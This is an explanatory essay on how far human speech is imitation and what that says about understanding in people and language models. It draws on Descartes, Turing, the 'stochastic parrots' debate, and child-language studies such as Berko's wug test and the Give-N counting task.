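# Imitating and simulating other people's speech, and what this shows about understanding in people and language models

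## Talking like others and understanding: the questions

People learn to talk from other people, and they can say a true sentence without knowing what it means. For example, a pupil in an oral exam is asked why the sky is blue and correctly answers that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The textbook has nearly the same sentence, so the examiner can't tell yet whether the pupil understands scattering or memorised the line. Examiners usually then ask something the textbook leaves out, such as why sunsets are red.

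Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this classroom problem a subject of research and public dispute. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. It gets much of its ability from learning to continue what people wrote. Some researchers think it resembles the pupil who learnt the line by heart, on a far larger scale. Others answer that people also talk by reusing what they hear. The dispute draws on linguistics, psychology and the philosophy of mind, where people argued about imitation long before language models existed.

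### Parrots, machines and the oral exam

The comparison with parrots is almost four centuries old. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that look and act like people and offered two ways to tell them apart from real people. The first is conversation. He allowed that a machine could utter words that fit what happens to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But he thought no machine could vary its words enough to reply to whatever is said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second is the range of situations it can handle. Reason can be used on any occasion, he argued, but a machine needs a particular part for each action, and no machine could hold enough parts for everything that happens in life.

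Descartes then applied both tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can utter words, but they cannot speak "so as to show that they understand what they say". (Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language* has "they think what they are saying", which is closer to the French and emphasizes the thought behind the words.) People born deaf and mute lack the use of the speech organs, yet they invent signs to make their thoughts known. This rules out the explanation that animals merely lack the right organs. Descartes concluded that animals have no reason at all. That goes well beyond his evidence, since a parrot that is unable to converse could still think about food.

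On the standard reading, Descartes's two tests detect a faculty of reason, and critics object that he badly underrated what machines can imitate, even by the standards of his own century. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* disputes that reading. Whatever he meant by the tests, language models now reply aptly to most of what people type, so he was wrong to predict that machines could not. People still argue about whether apt replies show thought, as he inferred.

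Turing (1950) used the same observation for the opposite purpose. Alan Turing, a mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed the "imitation game", in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had objected that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it wrote it. Turing replied that examiners already deal with this kind of doubt by holding a *viva voce*, an oral exam, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

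His sample exam concerns a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick, Dickens's jolly gentleman, wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. The answers are unremarkable individually, but each question builds on the previous answer, so a speech prepared in advance would soon stop fitting.

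Turing argued that anyone who refuses to count good answers in such an exam as evidence of understanding will have trouble explaining how they know that other people think. He did not define understanding as doing well in the exam, though people sometimes credit him with that stronger claim, and he allowed that there is some mystery about consciousness.

### How a language model learns, and where "stochastic parrots" comes from

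Developers build a language model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. A program splits a collection of text, now trillions of words long, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token the writer actually used gets a somewhat higher probability next time.

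The usual penalty for a guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token. If the text "The examiner asked the pupil a" is followed by "question", the penalty is about 0.7 for a network that gave "question" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01. Nobody tells the network what a pupil is. Whatever it learns about grammar, schools or the physics of light, it learns because doing so lowers the penalty. To produce text, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Older models used only the last few words, while current ones use much longer stretches of text, which helps keep a whole page coherent.

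After pretraining, a network only continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce another, because in exam papers one question usually follows another. Post-training, the second stage, trains the network further towards the behaviour its developers want. Developers typically train it on sample conversations, then have it produce its own answers and reinforce those that people or other programs score highly. In mathematics and programming, the score can be based just on whether the answer is right. Improvements in AI abilities increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news story about an international scientific review.

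This affects the comparison with parrots. Pretraining aims, roughly, to make a model output what people would probably write, but post-training favours whatever scored well, which may be an answer few people would have written.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper largely about the harms of ever larger language models, such as the prejudices they absorb from web text. The phrase sums up one of the paper's arguments, that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, explained the wording in an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). "Stochastic" means random but according to a probability distribution,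 so the output need not repeat the training data verbatim. She now thinks it is better to base the metaphor on the verb "to parrot" than on the bird, since actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind.

In their 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues supported the claim by arguing that languages pair forms with meanings, while the training data contain only the forms. They also argued that when people talk, they intend to get something across, rely on common ground, and keep track of what the other person has in mind, whereas a language model does none of this and the reader supplies the missing meaning. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that English speakers apply meaning to well-formed English when they see it, so the output easily fools them.

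The paper also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from comprehension tests, to show that the models had been relying on those cues. That evidence concerned the models of the time and doesn't necessarily apply to later ones. But the argument from form, if sound, applies to any system trained on text alone, so better test scores alone can't refute it.

Bender recalled in the interview that she and her co-authors felt they were on thin ice with this part of the paper. In late 2020 most people used language models as components of transcription or translation systems, and few used them to write. After chatbots arrived, the phrase "stochastic parrot" spread far beyond the paper, and the American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* records a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck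 of OpenAI on whether chatbots really understand. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, complain that critics now either use the phrase to dismiss the models or soften their criticism as the models improve. They would rather ask what kind of working goes on in a model and who bears the burden of it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had a shorter response. He tweeted: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

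### Three questions

Altman's line is a joke with an argument inside it, and arguments of this sort tend to run together three questions:

- How far is human speech imitation?
- Do people know other minds by simulating them?
- Is producing human-like text evidence of understanding?

The question about speech is how often people say words because they heard others say them. This is a question about causes, which psychologists and linguists can partly answer by recording talk and counting.

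The question about other minds concerns mindreading, the philosophers' term for representing what other people believe, want, feel or intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example. Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who attributes this desire and these beliefs to Steve can explain why he has just gone out, and can meet him at the shop. Philosophers and psychologists dispute how people do this. Simulation theory holds that they mainly put themselves in the other person's place and use their own thinking to simulate that person's. Its rival, theory-theory, holds that they draw on mostly unspoken knowledge about how minds work.

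The question about evidence is what an observer may conclude from the words alone. An examiner can count an answer as evidence of understanding to the extent that a pupil who understands is more likely to give it than one who doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9 in 10 pupils who understand scattering would give the textbook sentence, and so would 8 in 10 of those who only crammed. An examiner who began at even odds should now put the chance of understanding at 53 per cent, barely higher than before. The examiner then asks the question about sunsets. If 8 in 10 of those who understand can answer it, against 1 in 10 of the crammers, a good answer raises the chance to 90 per cent (treating the two answers as independent). But if the crammers have also memorised a page on sunsets, the second answer is little better evidence than the first. Much of the disagreement over language models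 is about how likely a system is to give such answers without understanding when its training text may include more commentary on the sonnet than any examiner has read.

If nearly everything people say were secondhand, that wouldn't show that they understand little, or that a model with the same phrases understands as much as they do. The pupil may understand the borrowed sentence perfectly well, and most people who can explain the blue sky got the explanation from somebody else. Bender's answer to the "so are you" argument, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, relies on this difference between borrowing a phrase and understanding it. She agrees that people learn phrases from others and reuse them, but says that they do it because the phrases mean something to them, and with the intent to communicate. Even someone who doubts her view of the models can accept that the origin of a phrase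 doesn't settle whether its user understands it. It also doesn't settle how people know other minds, since somebody who spoke entirely in borrowed phrases could be reading minds in either of the two ways.

If simulation theory is true, it describes how creatures with minds use them to understand others. A language model might predict what a jealous husband will say in a quite different way, perhaps from regularities in how jealous people talk, and whether that amounts to understanding him would still be an open question. If theory-theory is true, that doesn't count against the models either. A system that extracts regularities from text looks, if anything, slightly more like the theory-theorist's picture of a person than the simulationist's.

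Even if human-like text turned out to be excellent evidence of understanding, a child psychologist could not infer from this how much of what children say is copied.

The questions overlap in places. Bender, Gebru and colleagues treated keeping track of the other person's state of mind as part of communication, and denied that language models do this when generating text. Evidence that a model represents what a speaker believes would count against one of their premises, but it would not refute the argument from form.

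### Imitation, simulation and prediction

People often use "imitate", "simulate" and "predict" interchangeably when they talk about language models. Roughly, to imitate is to copy an output, to simulate is to re-run a process, and to predict is to assign probabilities to what comes next.

A chess player facing a familiar opponent could imitate him, predict his moves or simulate his thinking. She imitates him if she plays an opening because she saw him play it last week, which she can do without knowing why the moves are good. To predict his next move, she could look through a record of his games, find that he brought out his knight in 60 of 100 similar positions, and put the chance of a knight move at 60 per cent. Someone who barely knows the rules could make the same prediction from that record. To simulate his thinking, she could imagine being in his position with the aims and beliefs she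 thinks he has, choose a move in her own usual way, and attribute that decision to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this last case to introduce mental simulation, though the exact definition of the term is disputed.

The activities combine easily, which is partly why people confuse them. Simulating an opponent is one way to predict him, and keeping a tally of his moves is another, so you can't tell from a good forecast how the forecaster made it. An imitator may reproduce a move without forecasting anything. Prediction can also be used to produce what looks like imitation. If someone picks a move at random according to the forecaster's probabilities and plays it, the result will look like the opponent's style of play, whether or not anybody thought the position through as he would.

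A language model produces text in much this way. Pretraining teaches it to predict what people wrote, and sampling from its predictions yields text that resembles theirs. The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A network that reached this probability by counting phrases would therefore have the same loss as one that reached it by reproducing something like the writer's reasoning. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test them on new cases where the two methods would give different predictions, or examine the networks' internals.

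## How children learn to talk from other speakers

A child in Madrid learns to say "perro" and a child in Leeds learns to say "dog", so in some sense everybody learns to talk by imitation. But the child could be copying the sound, the purpose behind it, or the speaker's part in the conversation, and copying any of these can produce the same few words.

### Copying a sound, a purpose or a role

Suppose Anna, who is two, hears her father say "I'm helping you" as he zips up her coat. If she repeats "helping you" because she likes how it sounds, she is copying a sound, which she could do just as well in a language she didn't know. If she has seen what he is trying to do, she may copy the purpose and pull at the zip herself without saying anything. Or she may take over his role by tugging at his coat and telling him "I'm helping you", so that "I" now means Anna and "you" means her father.

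To use pronouns correctly, a child has to keep track of who is speaking, because "I" refers to the speaker and "you" to the listener, and people switch between these roles throughout a conversation. But everyone who talks to Anna calls her "you", and nobody else calls her "I". From that evidence alone, "you" could be another of her names. A child who copies what she hears exactly will say "you want juice" when she wants juice, and some children do talk like this for a while. To get it right, Anna has to say of herself what other people say of themselves, which means seeing that she can be the speaker too. Overhearing her parents probably helps, since they also call each other "you".

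Correct pronouns are weaker evidence of role swapping than they seem, because a child can use "I want" as a fixed phrase and get results without having worked out what "I" does. It is therefore useful to study role reversal without words. Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005), in *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants and children*, studied infants of 12 and 18 months, along with children who had autism or other developmental delays. In one kind of reversal, the adult did something to her own body and the child then did it to his own. In the other, the adult did something to the child and the child did it back to her. Many of the typically developing infants managed both kinds at both ages, although the younger ones found some of it harder. Infants can apparently swap roles with someone in a physical game at an age when most of them hardly use pronouns.

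Even copying a sound can involve thinking about the listener. A human throat can't reproduce the sound of a faulty engine, so someone imitating one for a mechanic has to pick a noise that the mechanic will recognise. In *A Computational Model of Human Vocal Imitation*, Caren, Chandra and colleagues (2025) modelled a speaker with a simulated vocal tract who reasons about how a listener would interpret each noise. Without fitting the model to any data, they predicted the types of speech sound that people choose when they imitate real-world noises, with an R² of about 0.81 (1 would be a perfect prediction). They suggest that vocal imitation may be a basis of early language learning, but predicting these imitations well doesn't show that.

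### Skinner's rewards and Chomsky's objections

The best-known attempt to explain speech without any such reasoning came from B. F. Skinner, a psychologist famous for his experiments on rats and pigeons. In his standard experiment, a rat in a box presses a bar, gets a food pellet, and then presses the bar more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. If pellets come only while a light is flashing, the rat learns to press only then. An experimenter can train an animal to do surprisingly complicated things by rewarding closer and closer approximations to them.

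In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner proposed that people learn to speak and continue speaking through the same process. A child says something like "milk" when there is milk around, somebody responds, and the child becomes more likely to say it in similar situations. Skinner thought this process also explained imitation, because a child alone in the nursery automatically reinforces himself when he makes sounds he has heard from other people.

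In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) objected mainly to how Skinner applied terms from animal experiments to speech. "Stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings when an experimenter controls a light and counts a rat's lever presses. With those meanings, the terms apply to almost nothing that people say, and if Skinner stretches them to fit ordinary talk, they become new names for familiar things. For instance, Skinner had suggested that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked how Skinner would explain it if the person had instead said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, or had mentioned last summer's camping trip. Skinner could only answer that some other property controlled that response, and nobody can identify the property until the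 person has spoken, so the theory predicts nothing.

Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. Skinner allowed that a writer's reinforcement might come from readers centuries later. Chomsky argued that calling something reinforcing in such cases just means that the person wants or likes it.

Chomsky also pointed to learning without any evident reward. Once food was placed in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made far fewer errors than rats new to it. A young child of immigrants can quickly learn the local language perfectly from other children in the street, without anyone arranging rewards for correct grammar, while the parents still struggle despite trying much harder.

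In the review, Chomsky called it "quite beyond question" that children pick up a good deal by casually observing and imitating adults and other children. He was attacking the claim that they need carefully arranged reinforcement. The difficulty with imitation is that people say and understand sentences that nobody has said to them before. Bloom, Hood and Lightbown (1974) explained in *Imitation in Language Development* that, under Chomsky's theory of grammar, children have to learn the structure underneath sentences, which they can't repeat after someone because only the words are audible.

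To measure how much children repeat, Bloom and her colleagues then recorded six children as they progressed from single words to short combinations, mostly between 18 and 25 months, and collected more than 17,000 utterances. They counted an utterance as imitation only if the child, without prompting, repeated all or part of something another person had said within the last five utterances and added nothing to it. One boy, Peter, heard "tape recorder" and said "tape recorder". Allison heard her mother say "microphone" several times but kept calling it "man", apparently after the cameraman who had put it there.

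This difference between Peter and Allison was consistent. In every recording, at least 27 per cent of the different things Peter said occurred only as repetitions, and in the first it was 42 per cent. For Allison the share was never above 6 per cent. She and another girl, Gia, reached the stage of putting words together with hardly any repetition. To check whether the girls might be imitating after a longer delay, the researchers doubled the window to ten utterances, but they found only four more cases in all of Allison's recordings.

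So children can learn to talk without echoing the person in front of them. But Allison must have learnt "man" from somebody. If imitation means saying words because other people say them, she imitated as much as Peter did, only later. Bloom and colleagues knew that some writers used the term this broadly. They replied that if all of a child's behaviour is imitation, calling it imitation explains very little, and the behaviour still needs explaining. Allison heard every word she knows somewhere, but that doesn't explain why she picked "man" for a microphone.

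### One wug, two wugs

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko used made-up words to test whether four- to seven-year-olds understood how English words change form or had only memorised the forms they had heard. A child may have memorised "witches", but can't have heard the plural of a word the experimenter had just invented.

Berko showed picture cards to preschool and first-grade children in Massachusetts. One card showed a birdlike animal, and she told the child that it was a wug. She then showed two of the animals, and the child had to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Other cards were about a man who knew how to "rick" and had done so the day before, or a man who was "zibbing". Twelve college graduates also took the test, and Berko used their answers as the standard for correctness.

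Ninety-one per cent of the children said "wugs" and 90 per cent said "zibbing", but only 36 per cent gave "tasses" as the plural of "tass", although 91 per cent could give "glasses" as the plural of "glass". They seem to have known "glasses" as a word without drawing a general pattern from it. Most of the others said "two tass", with conviction. Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults have, roughly that a word is plural if it ends in an "s" or "z" sound, so "tass" needs nothing added.

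Jean Berko cautioned that "wugs" is limited evidence that a child knows which plural sound to use, because English speakers can't easily say a hissing "s" straight after a "g" and so tend to say "z" anyway. After "lun", "tor" or "kra", both sounds are pronounceable, so the child has to choose. Between 79 and 86 per cent of children got these plurals right. The rest repeated the singular, and none chose the wrong sound.

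The mistakes are in some ways better evidence than the correct answers. Only 17 per cent of the children, and none of the preschoolers, knew that a bell "rang" yesterday. Children who got it wrong said "ringed", the same kind of error as "goed" for "went". Adults don't say "ringed" or "goed", so a child is unlikely to have copied either word. The child has learned "-ed" from other people and added it to verbs that they don't use it with. Berko once misread the card and gave away the answer by telling a child that the bell rang. The child still said "ringed". When she corrected him, he replied that this was what he had said, and then said "ringed" again.

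Adults generalise too, but they sometimes follow different patterns from children. Three quarters of the adults gave the past tense of the invented verb "gling" as "glang" or "glung", on the model of "sang" and "clung". Among the children, 77 per cent gave an answer that counted as correct, nearly always "glinged".

The children in Berko's study may not have had a rule. A child might say "wugs" by analogy with particular words, because "wug" sounds like "bug" and "rug", and the test can't rule this out. But analogy also lets the child say things she has never heard, so she isn't just playing back stored words.

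At the end Berko asked the children why some everyday compound words have the names they have. One said that Friday is the day for fried fish, and another that an airplane is a plain thing that goes in the air. A child can use "Friday" correctly for years with a private theory of what it means, and no one will notice unless they ask. (One of the college graduates explained "handkerchief" as something you hold in your hand while you go "kerchoo", as a child had done.)

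### Whole phrases first, patterns later

Researchers disagree about how children get from hearing phrases to inventing forms like "wugs". Chomsky and his followers thought that much of the grammar is inborn. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and others developed a rival "usage-based" account, in which children build the grammar from phrases they have heard.

Children learn to talk roughly as follows. A child hears "Where's the ball?" while her mother looks under the sofa. She works out what her mother wants and learns the whole phrase along with its purpose. Later she hears "Where's the dog?" and "Where's the spoon?" and notices that the beginning stays the same while the end varies. She can now put new words in the gap in "Where's the ...?" As she learns more phrases like this, she notices what they have in common, and her categories gradually become more general. The handbook chapter *The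 usage-based theory of language acquisition* puts two skills at the centre of this process. Intention-reading is working out what a speaker is trying to do. It includes joint attention, where child and adult attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so. Pattern-finding is noticing what recurs across phrases, which lets the child go beyond the particular sentences she has heard.

This kind of imitation takes more than copying sounds. A child who copied "Where's the ball?" only as a sound would have no reason to say it when she had lost something.

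Both sides can explain why children say new things early on. A famous example is "allgone sticky", which a child is unlikely to have heard from an adult. Many researchers took such remarks as a sign that children have abstract grammatical categories from the beginning. In *The item-based nature of children's early syntactic development*, Tomasello agreed that the child must have some abstract knowledge, but argued that most early language is organised around particular words. A child could produce "allgone sticky" using just the pattern "allgone ___".

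Experiments with invented verbs help to decide between the accounts. If an experimenter says only "the ball is tamming", an adult who wants to say that Jim made the ball do it will readily say "Jim is tamming the ball". A child with general categories for verbs and objects should be able to do the same, whereas a child who learns each verb separately should stick to the sentence she heard. According to Abbot-Smith and colleagues (2001), in such experiments the ability grows gradually between two and three, and most children remain cautious until just before their third birthday. That fits the usage-based account well and doesn't conflict with Berko's results, since her youngest children were already four.

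The account also predicts that what small children say will stay close to what they have said before. *Early syntactic creativity* (Lieven, Behrens and colleagues, 2003) compared an hour of talk between a two-year-old girl and her mother with the previous six weeks of recordings and the mother's diary. The girl produced 295 utterances of more than one word, and 63 per cent of them repeated in full something she had said before. Of the new ones, 74 per cent differed from an earlier utterance by a single change, usually a different noun. So about nine in ten of her utterances either repeated an earlier one or changed it in one place.

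A larger study, *Two-year-old children's production of multiword utterances* (Lieven, Salomo and Tomasello, 2009), used a stricter method. The researchers recorded four children for five hours a week over six weeks and tried to build the utterances in the last two hours from earlier recordings. For example, Fraser's "a baby dragon" was new, but he had already said "a baby frog" and "a baby car", and had said "dragon" 18 times, so the researchers could derive the new phrase by substituting "dragon". They allowed a substitution only if the word had the right kind of meaning. They could account for 78 to 92 per cent of the distinct utterances, even though they had recorded only 7 to 10 per cent of what the children said.

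These numbers sound like a measure of imitation, and people could easily quote them as one, but the 2009 study compared the children only with themselves. It shows how much a two-year-old recycles her own phrases. Most of these presumably came from adults at some point. (The most complicated sentence in the collection, about Mummy just trying to lie down on the bed, sounded to the researchers exactly like something the girl's mother would say.)

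A worse problem for the traceback method is that it can also derive scrambled sentences from earlier speech. *The traceback method in child language acquisition research* (Hartmann, Koch and Endesfelder Quick, 2021) describes a test in which Kol and colleagues scrambled or reversed the words in children's sentences and succeeded almost as often as with the real ones. Their procedure differed from the original, but the success rate for scrambled sentences stayed fairly high when other researchers used the original procedure. A few words and phrases make up so much of everyday speech that one can assemble nearly anything from pieces of recent speech. Hartmann and colleagues add that the high success rates are also compatible with theories that keep an inborn core of grammar. The invented verbs are therefore better evidence for the usage-based account than these success rates, because with an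 invented verb the experimenter knows exactly what the child has heard.

### Reciting numbers before knowing them

Children say words before they understand them, and this is clearest in counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but may hand over a handful of toys when asked for three.

Psychologists test this with the Give-N task. For example, the experimenter puts out ten or fifteen toy fish and asks the child to make four jump into a pond. *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 210 papers that used some version of the task, with over 15,000 children, mostly from North America and Europe. The standard picture comes from Karen Wynn, who refined the task around 1990. She found that some children were "counters", who counted out whatever number she asked for, and others were "grabbers". A grabber might get one and two right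 but took an arbitrary handful when asked for four. If the experimenter asked how many there were, the child might correctly count "one, two, three, four, five". When the experimenter then said that she had wanted four and asked the child to fix it, the child often couldn't, despite having just said the number of fish aloud.

Children typically go through the same steps:

- From about two, they can recite the list, but the words have no exact meaning for them.
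- Between about two and four, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", one at a time. A "two-knower" reliably hands over one or two objects and fails at three, even if she can recite to ten.
- After that they grasp what psychologists call the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count tells you how many things there are. They can now produce any number they can count to. Wynn's counters were mostly older than three and a half.

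*Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, by Le Corre and colleagues, reports Wynn's finding that the period in between lasts about a year. During that time children rarely used counting to find out how many things there were. Children may even give the last word of a count as if answering "how many?" after skipping objects or muddling the order, or may take that word to apply to the last object instead of the whole group. They have learned the routine of ending on a number but not what makes it useful.

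Researchers have found these steps in a range of languages and cultures, but Wege and colleagues show that the boundaries depend partly on the scoring. Suppose a child hands over three fish when asked for three, and also three when asked for four. About half of the studies that sort children into these levels would count the second answer as evidence against her knowing "three", and the others wouldn't, so she could be a two-knower in one laboratory and a three-knower in another. Some researchers credit a child with the cardinal principle once she can give five objects, while others require six, or even ten. Recent studies have also found children who can give five but fail at six or seven, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a single insight covers all the larger numbers. These scoring problems affect where one level ends and the next begins, but they don't explain why a child can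 count five fish aloud and still be unable to turn them into four.

Researchers disagree about how the recited words get their meaning. Some psychologists think that people are born ready to form number concepts. On a strong version of this view, children already understand what counting is for, but fail to hand over the right number of objects because the task is hard to carry out. But children who can give only the first few numbers also do worse when a puppet does the counting, even though that task requires them to do much less.

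Others start from what infants can do. Condry and Spelke (2008) describe two number systems that researchers have found in infants and other primates. One keeps track of up to three or four individual objects exactly, and the other gives a rough sense of larger amounts. The exact system would explain why children learn "one", "two" and "three" first and then get stuck. Susan Carey developed the best-known version of this account, in which the child eventually notices that each step from "one" to "three" adds one object, and guesses that the pattern continues. She can then use the order of the memorised list to work out that "six" is one more than "five", which she can't see at a glance.

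If number words get their first meanings from the rough sense of amount instead, a child's understanding should improve smoothly. Her errors should cluster around the number she was asked for, and a two-knower's accuracy shouldn't drop sharply at three. Lee and Sarnecka (2011) built a statistical model of children's answers to compare a stage theory with an approximate theory like this one, in which a child's knowledge stays much the same while her performance improves. Defenders of sharp stages have to explain the children who manage five and fail at seven, but it is harder to explain with rough amounts alone why children learn "one", "two" and "three" slowly and in strict order.

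On all of these accounts, the child gets the list by imitation. She has to, because nothing about three fish suggests the sound "three". She also has to learn "dog", the "-ed" in "ringed" and every other convention of her language this way. Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter (2007) argued that this ability to learn through other people and to do things together with them sets human thinking apart more than individual brainpower does. But the grabber wouldn't have learned what her "five" was for by reciting more, just as Anna wouldn't learn when to call herself "I" by hearing "you" more often.

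Sharing attention with an adult helps a child a lot in learning "ball", because there is a ball to look at. It helps less with "three". An adult who points at three yellow fish is also pointing at fish and at something yellow, so the child has to work out what three fish, three spoons and three jumps have in common. That may be one reason why a child who can say "three" at age two can take another year or more to understand it.

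## How much of adult talk is imitation

Adults know what "three" means, but they also say many things they only half understand. Someone who calls a new phone a "quantum leap" may know nothing about quanta, and usually nobody minds. Some writers think much of adult conversation works like this, with people saying the sort of thing people usually say. To judge how much, it helps to define talking as a typical speaker would.

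### What a typical speaker would say

Suppose a researcher records what every customer in a town says when a shop assistant offers help. Say 40 per cent answer "I'm just looking, thanks", 20 per cent say "No, thank you", and the other 40 per cent ask for something, nearly all in different words. The recordings give a probability distribution over utterances, P(u | c), which is the probability that a member of the community says u in context c. A typical speaker is someone whose words are a likely draw from that distribution, as if she had picked a recording at random and repeated it.

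A speaker who draws from a distribution will sometimes say less likely things. A customer who always gave the likeliest answer, "I'm just looking, thanks", could never ask for the shoes she wanted. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single likeliest sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads, and 100 in a row would be extremely rare.

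A typical speaker doesn't have to repeat stored sentences either. "Have you got these in green for a child with wide feet?" may be new to the shop, but it's an ordinary request. A customer who recited a speech from Hamlet would be repeating stored sentences but not talking like a typical customer. Nearly every long sentence is rare. If each word of a ten-word sentence had a one in ten chance of following the words before it, the whole sentence would have a one in ten billion chance. So for anything longer than a stock reply, a "likely draw" has to mean that the words are about as predictable, on average, as other people's words in that context.

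People can also speak grammatically without sounding like typical speakers. *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* compares "my grandma's sick" with "the mother of my father is stricken by disease". The two mean roughly the same thing, but native speakers say the first.

The definition only works if several people can share the context. If the context included everything a customer knows and wants, no one else would ever have been in it, and whatever she said would be typical. The definition also covers only the words, not how the speaker produced them. Two waiters who add up the same bill will both say £46, though neither copied the other. So evidence that people talk like typical speakers isn't yet evidence that they imitate.

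### Talking without concentrating

The economist Robin Hanson made a strong version of the claim in his blog post "Better Babblers". After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought the median student mostly learns "low order correlations", such as which words go together and which combinations sound good. A student might learn this way that "supply" goes with "demand" but be unable to work out how a bad harvest affects the price of bread. Hanson says most students get an exam question wrong when the right answer differs from the one these associations suggest.

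He thought simple correlations were also enough for most polite conversation, such as remarks about the weather or somebody's ill mother, and for much of what public intellectuals say about topics they don't understand. He called this "babbling". He added that it isn't meaningless but often sounds deeper than it is. His evidence was his own experience, and he gave no figures.

Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, connected Hanson's post with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The samples OpenAI had published looked normal when she skimmed them, but she found contradictions when she read them carefully. A press release about unicorns gave the animals one distinctive horn and, a sentence later, four. In a fantasy story, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when they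 were looking for mistakes.

Unlike GPT-2, current models seldom contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, so careful reading no longer exposes them in this way. She is still right that people who skim miss contradictions. But a reader who skims past the extra horns wouldn't necessarily write them, so this isn't much evidence about how people produce speech.

Constantin drew on her experience of interviewing job applicants. They all seemed bright, but most couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and those who could had seemed no brighter in conversation than those who couldn't. This suggests that pleasant conversation is poor evidence of mathematical ability. The applicants may still have thought about what they were saying, because describing your last job takes some thought even though it doesn't require maths.

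Others make a milder claim. O'Connor (2023), in *A linguistic anthropologist explains how humans are like ChatGPT*, accepts Chomsky's point that people can produce endless new sentences, but says that they usually don't. He catches himself repeating his father's sayings to his daughter. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, compare speech to a collage made from pieces of existing works. They agree that much of what people say is cliché, and that a machine could just as easily have produced it. But they think that a speaker's intention, which may be vague when she starts a sentence, guides how she puts the words together.

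### The hungry child and the homework

Wallis (2024), in *LLMs and the Human Condition*, goes further and tries to use copying to explain even the parts of conversation that seem to need mindreading. He thinks that people mostly act out practices, which are familiar sequences of interaction with a beginning, a middle and an end. They learn these by copying others at a shallow level and noticing which actions lead to which results. Someone who recognises the beginning of a practice can predict its end and, if she wants that end, play her part. For example, when a man walks up to a cash machine with a card in his hand, onlookers expect him to withdraw money. They seem to know what he has in mind, but on this account they have only recognised what usually comes next.

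In Wallis's main example, a child tells his mother that he is hungry. Wallis thinks the child says this because it has often led to food, whether or not he also means the words. His mother asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework. Her question has nothing to do with food, yet no English speaker finds it strange. The child recognises the start of another practice, checking homework, and has to choose whether to go along with it. He may reason consciously about this choice, but he would be reasoning about practices and his mother's power over him, not about her thoughts.

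The boy says "Yeah" and asks what there is to eat. His mother wants to read the homework and asks him for the capital of Brazil. He says Rio de Janeiro, she tells him to think about it, and he says Brasilia. He asks whether he can eat now, and she says she'll let him have something later. He knows from experience what will happen if he keeps nagging, so he goes back to answering and waiting. She asks for the capital of Venezuela, he says Caracas, and she says "Fine". When she doesn't ask another question, he asks again what he can eat. She offers cereal and he says "Sure". He'll know what to expect the next time she brings up geography, so it will look as if he can read her mind.

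Wallis presents this as a transcript of a real conversation, but he took it from *Dialogue Games* (Mann, 1988). Mann says there that he composed the dialogue to illustrate his own theory, and warns that results based only on invented dialogues are suspect. The dialogue is therefore useful for comparing the two theories but can't show which is right about real families.

In Mann's theory, people in conversation pursue goals and let each other see what they are. A "dialogue game" is a convention for doing this. It consists of a goal for the person who starts it, goals for the other person to take on, and conditions that both treat as true while it lasts, such as that the other person is willing to help. One person bids to start a game, and the other can accept or refuse without saying so openly.

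On Mann's account, the child understands the homework conversation because he keeps track of what he and his mother are each trying to do. When he says he is hungry, he is asking for permission to eat, and his mother refuses by pursuing a goal of her own. When he brings up food again, he is trying to end the homework check, and she refuses that too by carrying on. She already knows the capital of Brazil and wants to find out whether he does. She says "Think about it" to reject Rio, and "it" refers to the question rather than the city. "I'll let you have something later" is a promise rather than a forecast, and "something" means food.

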